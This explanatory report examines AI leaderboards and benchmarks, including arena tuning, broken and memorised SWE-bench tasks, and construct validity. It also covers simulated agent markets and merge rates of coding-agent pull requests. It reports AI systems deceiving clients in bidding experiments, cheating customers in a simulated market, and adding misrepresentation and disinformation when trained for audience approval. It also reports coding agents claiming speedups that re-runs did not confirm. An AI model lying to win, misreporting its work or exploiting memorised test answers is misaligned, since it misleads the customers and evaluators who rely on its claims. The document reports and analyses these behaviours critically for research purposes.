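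When the auditors raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a set of 500 fixed prompts graded by a language model, not by human voters. That does limit the claim, but Singh and colleagues report a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard and the arena itself. The experiment suggests that a developer can tune a model to the arena's style without improving it much elsewhere. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular with the arena's visitors.

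Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It also keeps a public list of retired models. The auditors had counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing, compared with 47 on the official list. Providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests with them. Arena has not adopted the auditors' first recommendation, to publish every score.

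### A coding benchmark and its keepers

SWE-bench, the test that made Devin known, reuses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and the tests each project used to check its own fix. A model is given the report and the code but not the tests, and it solves the task if its change passes all of them. In 2024 OpenAI, which sells coding models, had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and selected 500 for a version called SWE-bench Verified.

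*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how laboratories put benchmark scores in launch posts, salespeople used them in slides, and the trade press reported them as proof that a model was ready for business. It cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. One task asks for a feature in a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests look for a function named "get_annotation", which the task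 description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name would fail.

The 59.4 per cent is a share of only the tasks the auditors examined, all of which had given o3 trouble. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 per cent. An agent that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

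Some models passed the faulty tests because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce a task's description and the original fix from little more than the task's ID number. Among the top-scoring models, a higher score could reflect better programming or more memorization of these particular projects.

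OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, but retracted the recommendation five months later after a similar audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1 per cent to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30 per cent. The best score on the same tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the model with the best score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, some of which have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes.

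OpenAI deserves credit for publishing faults in two benchmarks it had promoted. But Ganhotra points out that it did not release its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the faulty tasks. He wants every leaderboard to carry an audit trail that includes a second score on the cleaner tasks. Developers have meanwhile begun to headline results on their own tests. OpenAI reported 73.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark, against 68.5 per cent for the previous model, but did not disclose what the benchmark contained, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

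*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined how faulty tasks affect results on SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, using 35 published runs on its 98 milestones. In 25 milestones, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the instructions didn't give and an agent couldn't infer. Units of code with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6 per cent of runs, against 48.4 per cent for comparable units without one. But the ranking of the agents held up when Ding removed the affected tests.

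This kind of fault may therefore matter little to an investor comparing agents, but it would mislead a customer who took a score of 70 per cent to mean that the agent will handle 70 per cent of her team's bugs. Ding's result covers only one fault on one benchmark, and memorised answers could change the agents' ranking as well as their scores if some developers trained on more of the test material than others. Passing the tests also doesn't establish that maintainers would accept the code.

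### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before computer scientists did, because nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a test score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. A benchmark of "reasoning" has low construct validity if models that do well on it are good only at its question format rather than at reasoning in general.

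In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assessed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. Starting with mostly simple keyword searches, they narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that each introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine specialists then recorded how each paper defined what its benchmark measured, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions.

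About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was common in alignment benchmarks, since people disagree about what "harmless" means. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 27 per cent chose at least part of their material because it was easy to obtain, which can subtly distort results. For example, the questions in a mathematics exam that forbids calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

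Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. In the rest, readers can't tell whether a model's lead is due to chance. Arena does better than most because it publishes margins of error, even if headlines leave them out.

These figures describe academic practice up to 2024, and the benchmarks in conference papers may not be the ones that laboratories quote at launches. The judgements were also partly subjective, since agreement between two specialists coding the same paper was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences between reviewers are a weaker explanation for the finding that 47 per cent of the papers offered no evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

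Better construct validity would make a benchmark measure its subject more accurately, but that subject is nearly always something the system can do. Bean and colleagues limited their review to capabilities and left out papers only on technical matters such as speed or energy use, which was reasonable for their purpose. A benchmark could therefore satisfy every item on their checklist without recording anything about people outside the exchange between user and system.

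### Why costs to outsiders drop out

A benchmark has to compare systems on equal terms, so it usually gives one system one task at a time. Many external costs don't arise at that scale. Ten million automated emails can make an inbox useless, but a test of a single email would miss this because one email is harmless.

The test also ends when the system delivers its output. On SWE-bench, a change that passes the tests counts as a success even if it contains a security hole that thieves find a year later. In the arena, the visitor votes within minutes. Both benchmarks start only after the developer has collected the data and trained the model, so they don't count any harm or expense that work caused other people.

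Benchmarks score an AI system's work only from the standpoint of the people it was done for. Arena asks the person who typed the prompt to judge the responses. SWE-bench runs the tests of the software project being repaired. Even Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for coding agents, which lists price and time per task, counts only what the customer spends.

Web crawling imposes costs before the test begins. AI companies run crawlers, programs that download pages for training or to answer a user's question. The website's owner pays for the bandwidth and processing time each download uses. Owners can see this cost in their server logs and hosting bills, but it is harder to assign to a particular AI model because some crawlers pose as ordinary browsers, and one company may use the same crawl for a search engine and several models. The loss of visitors who now get their answers from a chatbot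 is a separate cost, because it is lost business, like that of Citi's technology vendors.

A new data centre may need new power lines and substations. Depending on regulators' rules, either its owner pays for them or the utility spreads part of the expense over all its customers' bills, in which case households bear a real cost of somebody else's computing. Data centres can also raise the market price of power, but this increase is largely a transfer from customers to the owners of power stations.

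How much AI contributes to either effect is open to dispute. Data centres also run ordinary websites, video and storage, and bills rise for other reasons, such as fuel prices and the replacement of old lines. A large, steady customer can even lower other people's bills if it pays enough of the network's fixed costs. No one could therefore simply add a column for "higher electricity bills" to a table of chatbots, though none of this makes the cost zero.

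### Widening the test

Benchmarks change all the time, so later ones may cover what critics say is missing today. The people who write the tasks can change too. Terminal-Bench-Science, led by researchers at Stanford University, takes its 70 tasks from scientists' own work and gives model developers and data vendors no role in setting the standard. This makes companies less likely to define success as what their products already do well. But the benchmark still tests only whether one agent can finish one task.

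Tests can also cover users' welfare. A tester could check for manipulation by having a scripted user say goodbye to a chatbot and seeing whether it tries to make the user feel guilty about leaving. A test of companionship could use a script about a lonely person, with graders recording whether the chatbot claims to have feelings or encourages the user to see friends. Such tests would catch behaviour that raises engagement figures. But a bond forms over months, and a chatbot that behaves well in a ten-minute script may still take up too much of someone's life. Testers would also need a defensible definition of wellbeing, a contested concept of the kind that gave Bean and colleagues trouble.

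A third approach is to add evidence from real use. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, combine 18 public signals about 50 AI agents into one index:

score = 0.35 × benchmarks + 0.25 × adoption + 0.20 × sentiment + 0.20 × ecosystem health

Adoption here means downloads, installations and "stars" on the code-sharing site GitHub. Sentiment comes from software that classifies posts on sites such as Reddit and Hacker News as favourable or unfavourable. Ecosystem health includes how many people contribute to a project and how recently they updated it. The three researchers, who all list OpenMesh AI among their affiliations, say they chose the weights by judgement. When they changed any one weight by ten percentage points, none of the five agents they show moved more than one place in the ranking.

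Gao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, between benchmark performance and adoption, and conclude that a high score doesn't predict wide use. The data are too incomplete to strongly support this conclusion. Only 11 of the 50 agents had a score on SWE-bench Verified, and an agent with no published benchmark score receives a neutral 0.5. An agent with no public code or marketplace listing receives zero for the adoption signals that its makers don't publish.

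OpenAI's Codex, for example, has an adoption score of zero. Devin has large corporate customers and came third of the 11 agents on SWE-bench Verified, but it came ninth on the combined index for the same reason. In a second test, on the 35 agents with public code, benchmarks and sentiment together had a correlation of 0.52 with GitHub stars. Good scores and popularity may well be more closely related than the first figure suggests.

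Unlike benchmarks, an index of this kind can show that developers have stopped maintaining an agent, or that users dislike it despite its high scores. But including adoption in the rating creates a new problem, because adoption is close to what fitness means here. If buyers follow the index, an already popular agent gets a better rating, which brings it more users and raises its rating again, whether or not it serves them well.

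None of the 18 signals records a cost to outsiders. A website owner who complains on Hacker News about a badly behaved agent would slightly lower its sentiment score, but such costs have almost no other way to affect the measurements. That complaint would also be hard to tell from a user's complaint about the price, and popular agents already tend to attract more criticism.

Benchmark designers could test agents in a simulated environment that includes bystanders, and count the requests an agent sends to other people's servers or the messages it sends to strangers. They could also meter the electricity used per task. These methods would measure some external costs, but they wouldn't show whether households paid for a new power line, which depends on the place and the regulator, or how many copies of the agent people will eventually run.

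Developers hold much of the missing information, including how many pages they crawl and how much power each model uses. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies when an agent would volunteer a measure that its evaluator didn't know existed. In its model, the evaluator pays the agent for a job whose difficulty only the agent knows. The agent gains by revealing a measure that singles out the hardest jobs, because the evaluator will then pay more for them. It prefers to conceal a measure that singles out the easiest. A university, for instance, would tell a government funder how many low-income students it admits, but not how much it expects from private donors.

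The model, which the researchers tried on data from ride-hailing companies, concerns costs that the agent itself bears. A developer has still less to gain by volunteering a measure of the costs it imposes on others, since no customer will pay it more for doing so. Someone with the power to demand the figures would have to know which ones to ask for.

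## Experiments with competing populations of AI agents

In a laboratory, unlike in a real market, researchers can write the payment rule and measure traits that it leaves out. Several groups did this with language models in 2025 and 2026.

### An arithmetic market with two payment rules

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest of these experiments. The market had 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and its only tool was for submitting the answer.

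Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer but nothing for length, so it broke even if 80 per cent of its answers were right. In the other, it paid no fine for wrong answers but was charged 1 unit for every token it wrote, so it broke even at 100 tokens per answer. (Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write.)

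An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The newcomer used this prompt and started with 1,000 units. The researchers ran each market ten times and ran a version without any payments. The table gives the averages.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
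|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The fall to 10 per cent is the important result because no rule penalised accuracy. Agents that worked through the multiplication step by step ran up bills and went bankrupt. The surviving prompts contained instructions to keep quiet, and one late prompt included the line "You are a silent calculator". In the market that fined errors, late prompts had lines such as "Double-check your calculations".

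In the market that charged for tokens, the number of tokens per correct answer (average tokens divided by average accuracy) rose from about 835 at the start to about 1,600 at the end. The market that fined errors finished at about 470, although it didn't charge for tokens.

The agents could not have planned this. Nobody told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rules either. Only the mix of prompts changed, which would appear in the Price equation as a negative covariance between fitness and accuracy.

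### Why the experiment needed a market without money

Rewriting can push prompts in a consistent direction even without selection. A language model rewriting a short instruction may tend to elaborate it, and a more elaborate prompt may lead to more careful work. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore added the neutral condition in the last row of the table. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with copies of other randomly chosen agents, with rewritten prompts. The copies still inherited traits with some variation, but success had no effect on which prompts spread.

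Accuracy rose there too, from 38 to 67 per cent, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.117). The rise was still about half as large as the one in the market that fined errors, so rewriting alone may explain a good part of that improvement. The result from the token market is more secure, because selection in that market had to overcome any upward drift. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection, but not the higher token use in the market that fined errors, which was not significantly above the neutral level.

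The agents' ancestry is further evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent at the end descended from the same one of the original 20. This happened in none of the neutral runs, although agents left those runs at about the same rate.

Accuracy fell because it was correlated with token use. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection did not create the link. Sonnet 4.6 multiplies large numbers more accurately when it writes out the steps, at least with extended reasoning turned off, as it was here.

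Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew of this link. They demonstrated the mechanism but did not estimate how many other traits have such links. On a task where extra words add nothing, a charge per token might remove padding without affecting accuracy. They also used only one model and did not test a market that both charges for tokens and fines errors, which is closer to what a customer who checks the work would impose.

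### Models trained to please an audience

A signal can also change a single model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 readers with different personas, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The instructions always included a requirement to stay faithful to the source.

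The table shows results for the variant with comments. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9 per cent of its contests against the untrained one. The last two columns give the share of texts in which another model, GPT-4o, detected the harmful behaviour.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Harmful behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
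| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama.

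The paper's summary makes the effects look larger by reporting relative increases. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. It also pairs figures from different training runs, putting Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in vote share beside a 22.3 per cent rise in electoral disinformation from Qwen, trained without the readers' comments.

Some of the changes are too small to be strong evidence. Llama's increase in misrepresentation is about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. When GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three times, its results ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent, a wider gap than the increase itself. The number of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose much more, from about 17 to 49. But on the same task, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell.

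The test for disinformation was also narrow, because it only checked whether a text contained a number that was not in the source. It would flag a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure that the model drew from elsewhere, and it would miss a lie that contained no number.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a biography. Misrepresentation and populist language again increased, on average by 18 and 19 per cent respectively in relative terms. Electoral disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Training for approval often worsened at least one of these behaviours, but which ones depended on the model and the audience.

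Like the simulated readers, people in a survey preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). They only read the pitches and did not receive the products, so they could not check invented details such as one trained model's claim that a watch case was made of silicone.

### Agents that revise their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that change their own strategy. Pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile that fell short of what the client wanted. For example, one could meet the budget but not the deadline, and the other the reverse. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders said. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compared their statements with the profiles. After a session the agent learned whether it had won, reflected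 on the reasons and rewrote its instructions once.

The researchers tested six models under instructions that neither allowed nor forbade deception. The models won between 2 and 10 per cent of their contests before the revision and between 20 and 48 per cent after it. The share of an agent's turns that contained a falsehood rose in every model. For GPT-5, it rose from 64 to 78 per cent as the win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent.

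Lying was common from the start and became modestly more so. Depending on the model, between 84 and 94 per cent of sessions contained at least one false claim before any revision, and between 90 and 98 per cent did afterwards. Ying and colleagues describe the spontaneous emergence of deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that a rare alternative can't displace once it is common, but a single revision by one agent can't establish that.

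The low win rates before revision are also puzzling. They match the rates from contests in which each bidder made one proposal. In those contests, the two bidders together won at most 12 per cent of the time, even though the client had instructions to name one of them as the winner. This makes the size of the later improvement hard to interpret.

In a smaller test with ten scenarios, some agents received advice not to lie and to win by being the best option. Gemini then won every contest. Ying and colleagues conclude that honesty can win but transfers poorly to new situations. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won 67 per cent of contests with this advice and 100 per cent with advice to deceive. But the test did not really test honesty, because the agents' standing instructions still permitted lying, and Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session after the advice,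 compared with about 3.7 for agents without the advice.

### Users who copy their successful peers

The experiments so far mostly concern costs to the customer, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied external costs in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They give the example of an online service that slows down for all users if too many assistants use it heavily.

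The simulation had 512 users. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models had written their strategies in advance as short computer programs, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game, so the simulation could run for 2,000 generations without querying the models again.

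In each generation the assistants played games of 20 rounds in groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared earnings with a randomly chosen peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability:

P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(own earnings − peer's earnings))

A user copied an equally successful peer half the time. Earnings ranged from 0 to 1, and even the largest possible gap raised the chance of copying to only 73 per cent. A few random changes kept any option from disappearing.

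In the public goods game, each player has one unit per round and either keeps or contributes it. Contributions double in value, and the group shares them equally. Each player ends the round with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor in a group of 64 gets back only 2/64 of a unit from his own contribution, so he earns more by keeping it. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the shared resource game, players harvest a resource that grows back unless they take too much.

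The table shows where the populations settled, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is measured on a scale from 0 per cent, the lowest possible total for the group, to 100 per cent, the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
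| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In large groups, when users copied whichever strategies earned more, almost everyone ended up earning little. But when every member of a group used Claude's or GPT's collective strategies, the group managed the shared resource well at every size. Gemini's collective strategies reached only about half the possible welfare in groups of 64.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because chance sometimes put four cooperators together, and their high earnings attracted imitators. The payoffs probably helped too, because an agent that contributes a unit to the public good in a group of four gets half of it back, so it loses much less than it would in a larger group.

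Unlike Pilgrim and colleagues, they report no run without selection, but they did vary its strength. In large groups playing a public goods game, welfare was 19 per cent when earnings had little influence on copying, 4 per cent at the standard setting and 1 per cent when earnings had a strong influence. In small groups sharing a resource, stronger selection raised welfare from 83 to 91 and then 94 per cent. Selection there spread Gemini's strategies, which conserve the resource in small groups even under selfish instructions.

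The players in these games are anonymous and can't talk, make agreements or punish anyone, whereas people who share a real fishery or computer network often have some way of restraining one another. The simulated users have no brand loyalty and pay nothing to switch. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of possible risks rather than a forecast.

### Three ways for behaviour to change

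Selection between variants took place only in the experiments by Pilgrim and Willis. Pilgrim's agents kept the same prompt while they survived, and the population changed because some prompts left more copies than others. Willis's users switched to combinations that had worked well for others. El and Zou changed one model's parameters, and its drafts competed with each other. Ying's agents considered why they had lost and deliberately changed their approach.

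A developer would have to look for the problem in a different place in each case. With self-revision, the agent's written reasoning can reveal it. Ying and colleagues examined the agents' reflections and found that Gemini had explicitly chosen to deceive in 80 per cent of turns. Developers can test a model trained on audience votes before release, but the tests will find only the harms that the testers thought of. In Pilgrim's token market, no agent had bad intentions, so someone would have had to examine the payment rule or notice that accuracy was falling across the population.

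In all four experiments, something the signal left out (accuracy, truthfulness or other users' earnings) got worse in at least some conditions. This happened through different mechanisms, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one design. But the researchers mostly built the conflict into the setting. Pilgrim and colleagues picked a task with a known trade-off, Ying and colleagues gave every bidder something to hide, and Willis and colleagues used games that economists study because individual and common interests clash. Simulations cannot show how often real markets have payment rules like these, which depends on contracts and customers.

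Other rules select for usefulness. *Economy of Minds* (2026) simulated an economy of cooperating agents, in which those whose work helped later steps succeed accumulated wealth, survived longer and were the source of more new variants. In one run, the agent that carried out the plans left many descendants because it repeatedly took part in rewarded work, while the planner left comparatively few.

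In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) had AI agents bid for jobs on a simulated freelance platform, where they could skip a round of bidding to train instead. Under a flat fee, good work improved an agent's reputation but not its pay for that job. When the researchers multiplied the fee by a quality score, the clients' average benefit more than doubled, from 0.31 to 0.66, and it rose in every version of the market they tried. This rule was possible because the platform had a quality score for each finished job, which a client who can't judge the work would lack.

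### Buyers who could notice

Nobody in Pilgrim's market refuses a wrong answer, and the client in Ying's experiment never finds out that a bidder lied. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims, which might reduce the harm.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), four sellers and four customers, all played by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each customer had either a big or a small problem without knowing which, like a driver who takes a noisy car to a garage. A cheap treatment solved only small problems, but a seller could use it on a big problem and still charge the higher price. Customers learned how much they had gained or lost after each round, and they could stay out of the market and receive a guaranteed 1.6 units instead.

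Sellers told to maximise their own payoff almost always intended to give the cheap treatment for big problems. Few customers bought at first, but prices fell, and from the fourth round nearly all customers bought. They kept buying even when they could recognise the sellers who had cheated them. In those markets the four customers together earned 55 units on average, but they would have earned 102 by staying out.

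Customers did benefit from being able to recognise sellers when the sellers had no stated objective, earning 184 units against 103 when sellers were anonymous. Erlei and Meub also compared their markets with earlier experiments on people, in which reputation had steadier benefits. GPT-5.1 responded mainly to the price and seldom to the seller's incentive to cheat. One model's behaviour is weak evidence about other AI buyers, and only trials with human users can show what people would do.

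The customers in that experiment could not warn one another, because each knew only its own history. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a market where buyers learn a product's true quality after purchase and vote on how accurately the seller described it. Later buyers see the result. The market also includes a dishonest seller who operates several accounts, each with its own reputation.

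## Merged code as a signal: coding agents and the people who review them

Software projects provide some of the most detailed public records of people outside the laboratory accepting or refusing an AI system's work. GitHub, a code-sharing site, shows when an agent proposed a change, who commented on it and whether the project accepted, or merged, it. Researchers have used these records to study what a merge indicates about the code and who does the work that merge counts leave out.

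### From pull request to merge

The work often starts with an issue, which describes a bug or a requested feature. A maintainer, who helps look after the project, can assign the issue to an agent, which writes the code and opens a pull request explaining it. Automated tests run, reviewers comment, and the agent may revise its work before somebody merges the change or closes the request. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) shows GitHub's Copilot agent going through this process, including a second attempt after a reviewer's comment.

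A merge looks like a good signal because the reviewer knows the project and will have to live with the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the scheduling company Cal.com. The coding agent Devin reported cutting the running time of a calendar function from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Within three minutes a maintainer suggested a stricter speed test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened the request. Neither reported re-running the measurement.

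*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 57.7 per cent of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, and that only 24.2 per cent of all agent pull requests received a formal review. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit work through the account of the developer who launched them, and that developer may also merge it. In that case, the merge records that the developer accepted work she had requested. She may have read it carefully first, but GitHub has no record of that.

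The gap in speed persists in newer data. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 pull requests in Java projects. The median time to merge was 0.6 hours for changes written with an agent's help and 9.7 hours for those written by humans. Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors submitting pull requests, so there may have been nobody else to review the changes.

Review seems to be catching up with coding agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell from over 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, close to the 14 per cent rate for human pull requests. But some of the new reviewers are probably programs. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents.

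### Comparing the agents

Li and colleagues built AIDev, a dataset of pull requests made by coding agents. The release they describe runs up to August 2025 and holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects. A later version holds 2.7 million. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analyses the 71,677 of these from the better-known projects, and its merge rates are the newest for all six agents.

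| Agent | Pull requests | Projects | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 35,521 | 1,918 | 82.9% |
| Claude Code | 1,942 | 680 | 65.4% |
| Google Jules | 487 | 132 | 58.1% |
| Devin | 6,172 | 336 | 55.1% |
| Cursor | 4,059 | 689 | 52.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 23,496 | 3,791 | 50.8% |

The records end in October 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind these products. Even for 2025, the table is a poor guide to which agent wrote the best code.

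The agents' acceptance rates differ partly because they did different work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found higher acceptance for documentation and build settings than for new features and bug fixes, so an agent that mostly edits documentation will look better. The agents also get their tasks and submit their work differently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers assign issues to Copilot, while Devin can explore a project and pick tasks itself. Copilot opens a draft pull request when it starts a job, so abandoned jobs count against it, whereas a Codex user can review the result before opening a pull request.

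The choice of which pull requests to count matters as much. Copilot's rate rises to 68.0 per cent in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which used an earlier version of the data and kept only closed requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. Yu and colleagues counted open requests as not merged. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 Claude Code pull requests and found that 83.8 per cent were merged, just over half of them without further changes. A fairer test compares pull requests from the same people and projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one such test, in which Claude Code's pull requests were merged less often than human ones.

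Yu and colleagues give an example of how the mix of agents in a dataset can make merge rates misleading. Projects merged 55.6 per cent of the pull requests that carry a line crediting a co-author, against 77.5 per cent of the rest. This gap arises because Codex supplies half the data, rarely adds the line and has the highest merge rate. Among the other agents' requests, those with the line have a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher.

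Projects also differ greatly in how they handle agents' pull requests. Russo found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long an agent's pull request waits for a decision lies between projects, after allowing for the agent and the kind of change. In Qi and colleagues' sample of attempts to make software faster, acceptance was higher in projects with a stronger record of merging other agent submissions, rising from 33 to 84 per cent. It was no higher for fixes that came with tests. An agent can therefore gain merges by finding projects that readily accept agent submissions.

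A rejection is also weak evidence about the code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), the most common pattern was that reviewers gave the submission little or no attention before it was closed, and Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61 per cent of rejections. Investors face a further problem with the figure Cognition put first in its funding announcement, the rise in Devin's merged pull requests per day, because that count goes up when customers simply give Devin more work.

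### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified judge code by a project's tests instead of its reviewers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how much difference this makes. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

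The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR treated this rate as the human level, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted scored 50 per cent. On this adjusted scale, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when automatic tests did. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

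Reviewers refused some changes over style or the project's own conventions. They refused others because the change broke something else or did not fix the original problem, which is more worrying because the tests had missed it. GPT-5 did noticeably worse than the Anthropic models on code quality.

METR notes that each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally hear the objections and try again. It expects that better instructions would remove many of those objections. The reviewers also worked without the automated checks they usually rely on. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, after a check on 27 issues found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. The overly strict tests that OpenAI found could make the gap somewhat too large, but they can't explain why maintainers refused so many changes that did pass. The newest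 of the five models dates from September 2025, and the gap may well be smaller today.

Maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, so whether a change is merged depends partly on who happens to review it.

### What happens after the merge

A merge also happens too early to show whether the code works in the long run. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged agent changes that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. A separate test of 23 rejected changes confirmed only six of the claimed gains. Because the researchers selected the two groups by different criteria and tested them differently, the lower rate among rejected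 changes is only weak evidence that maintainers choose well.

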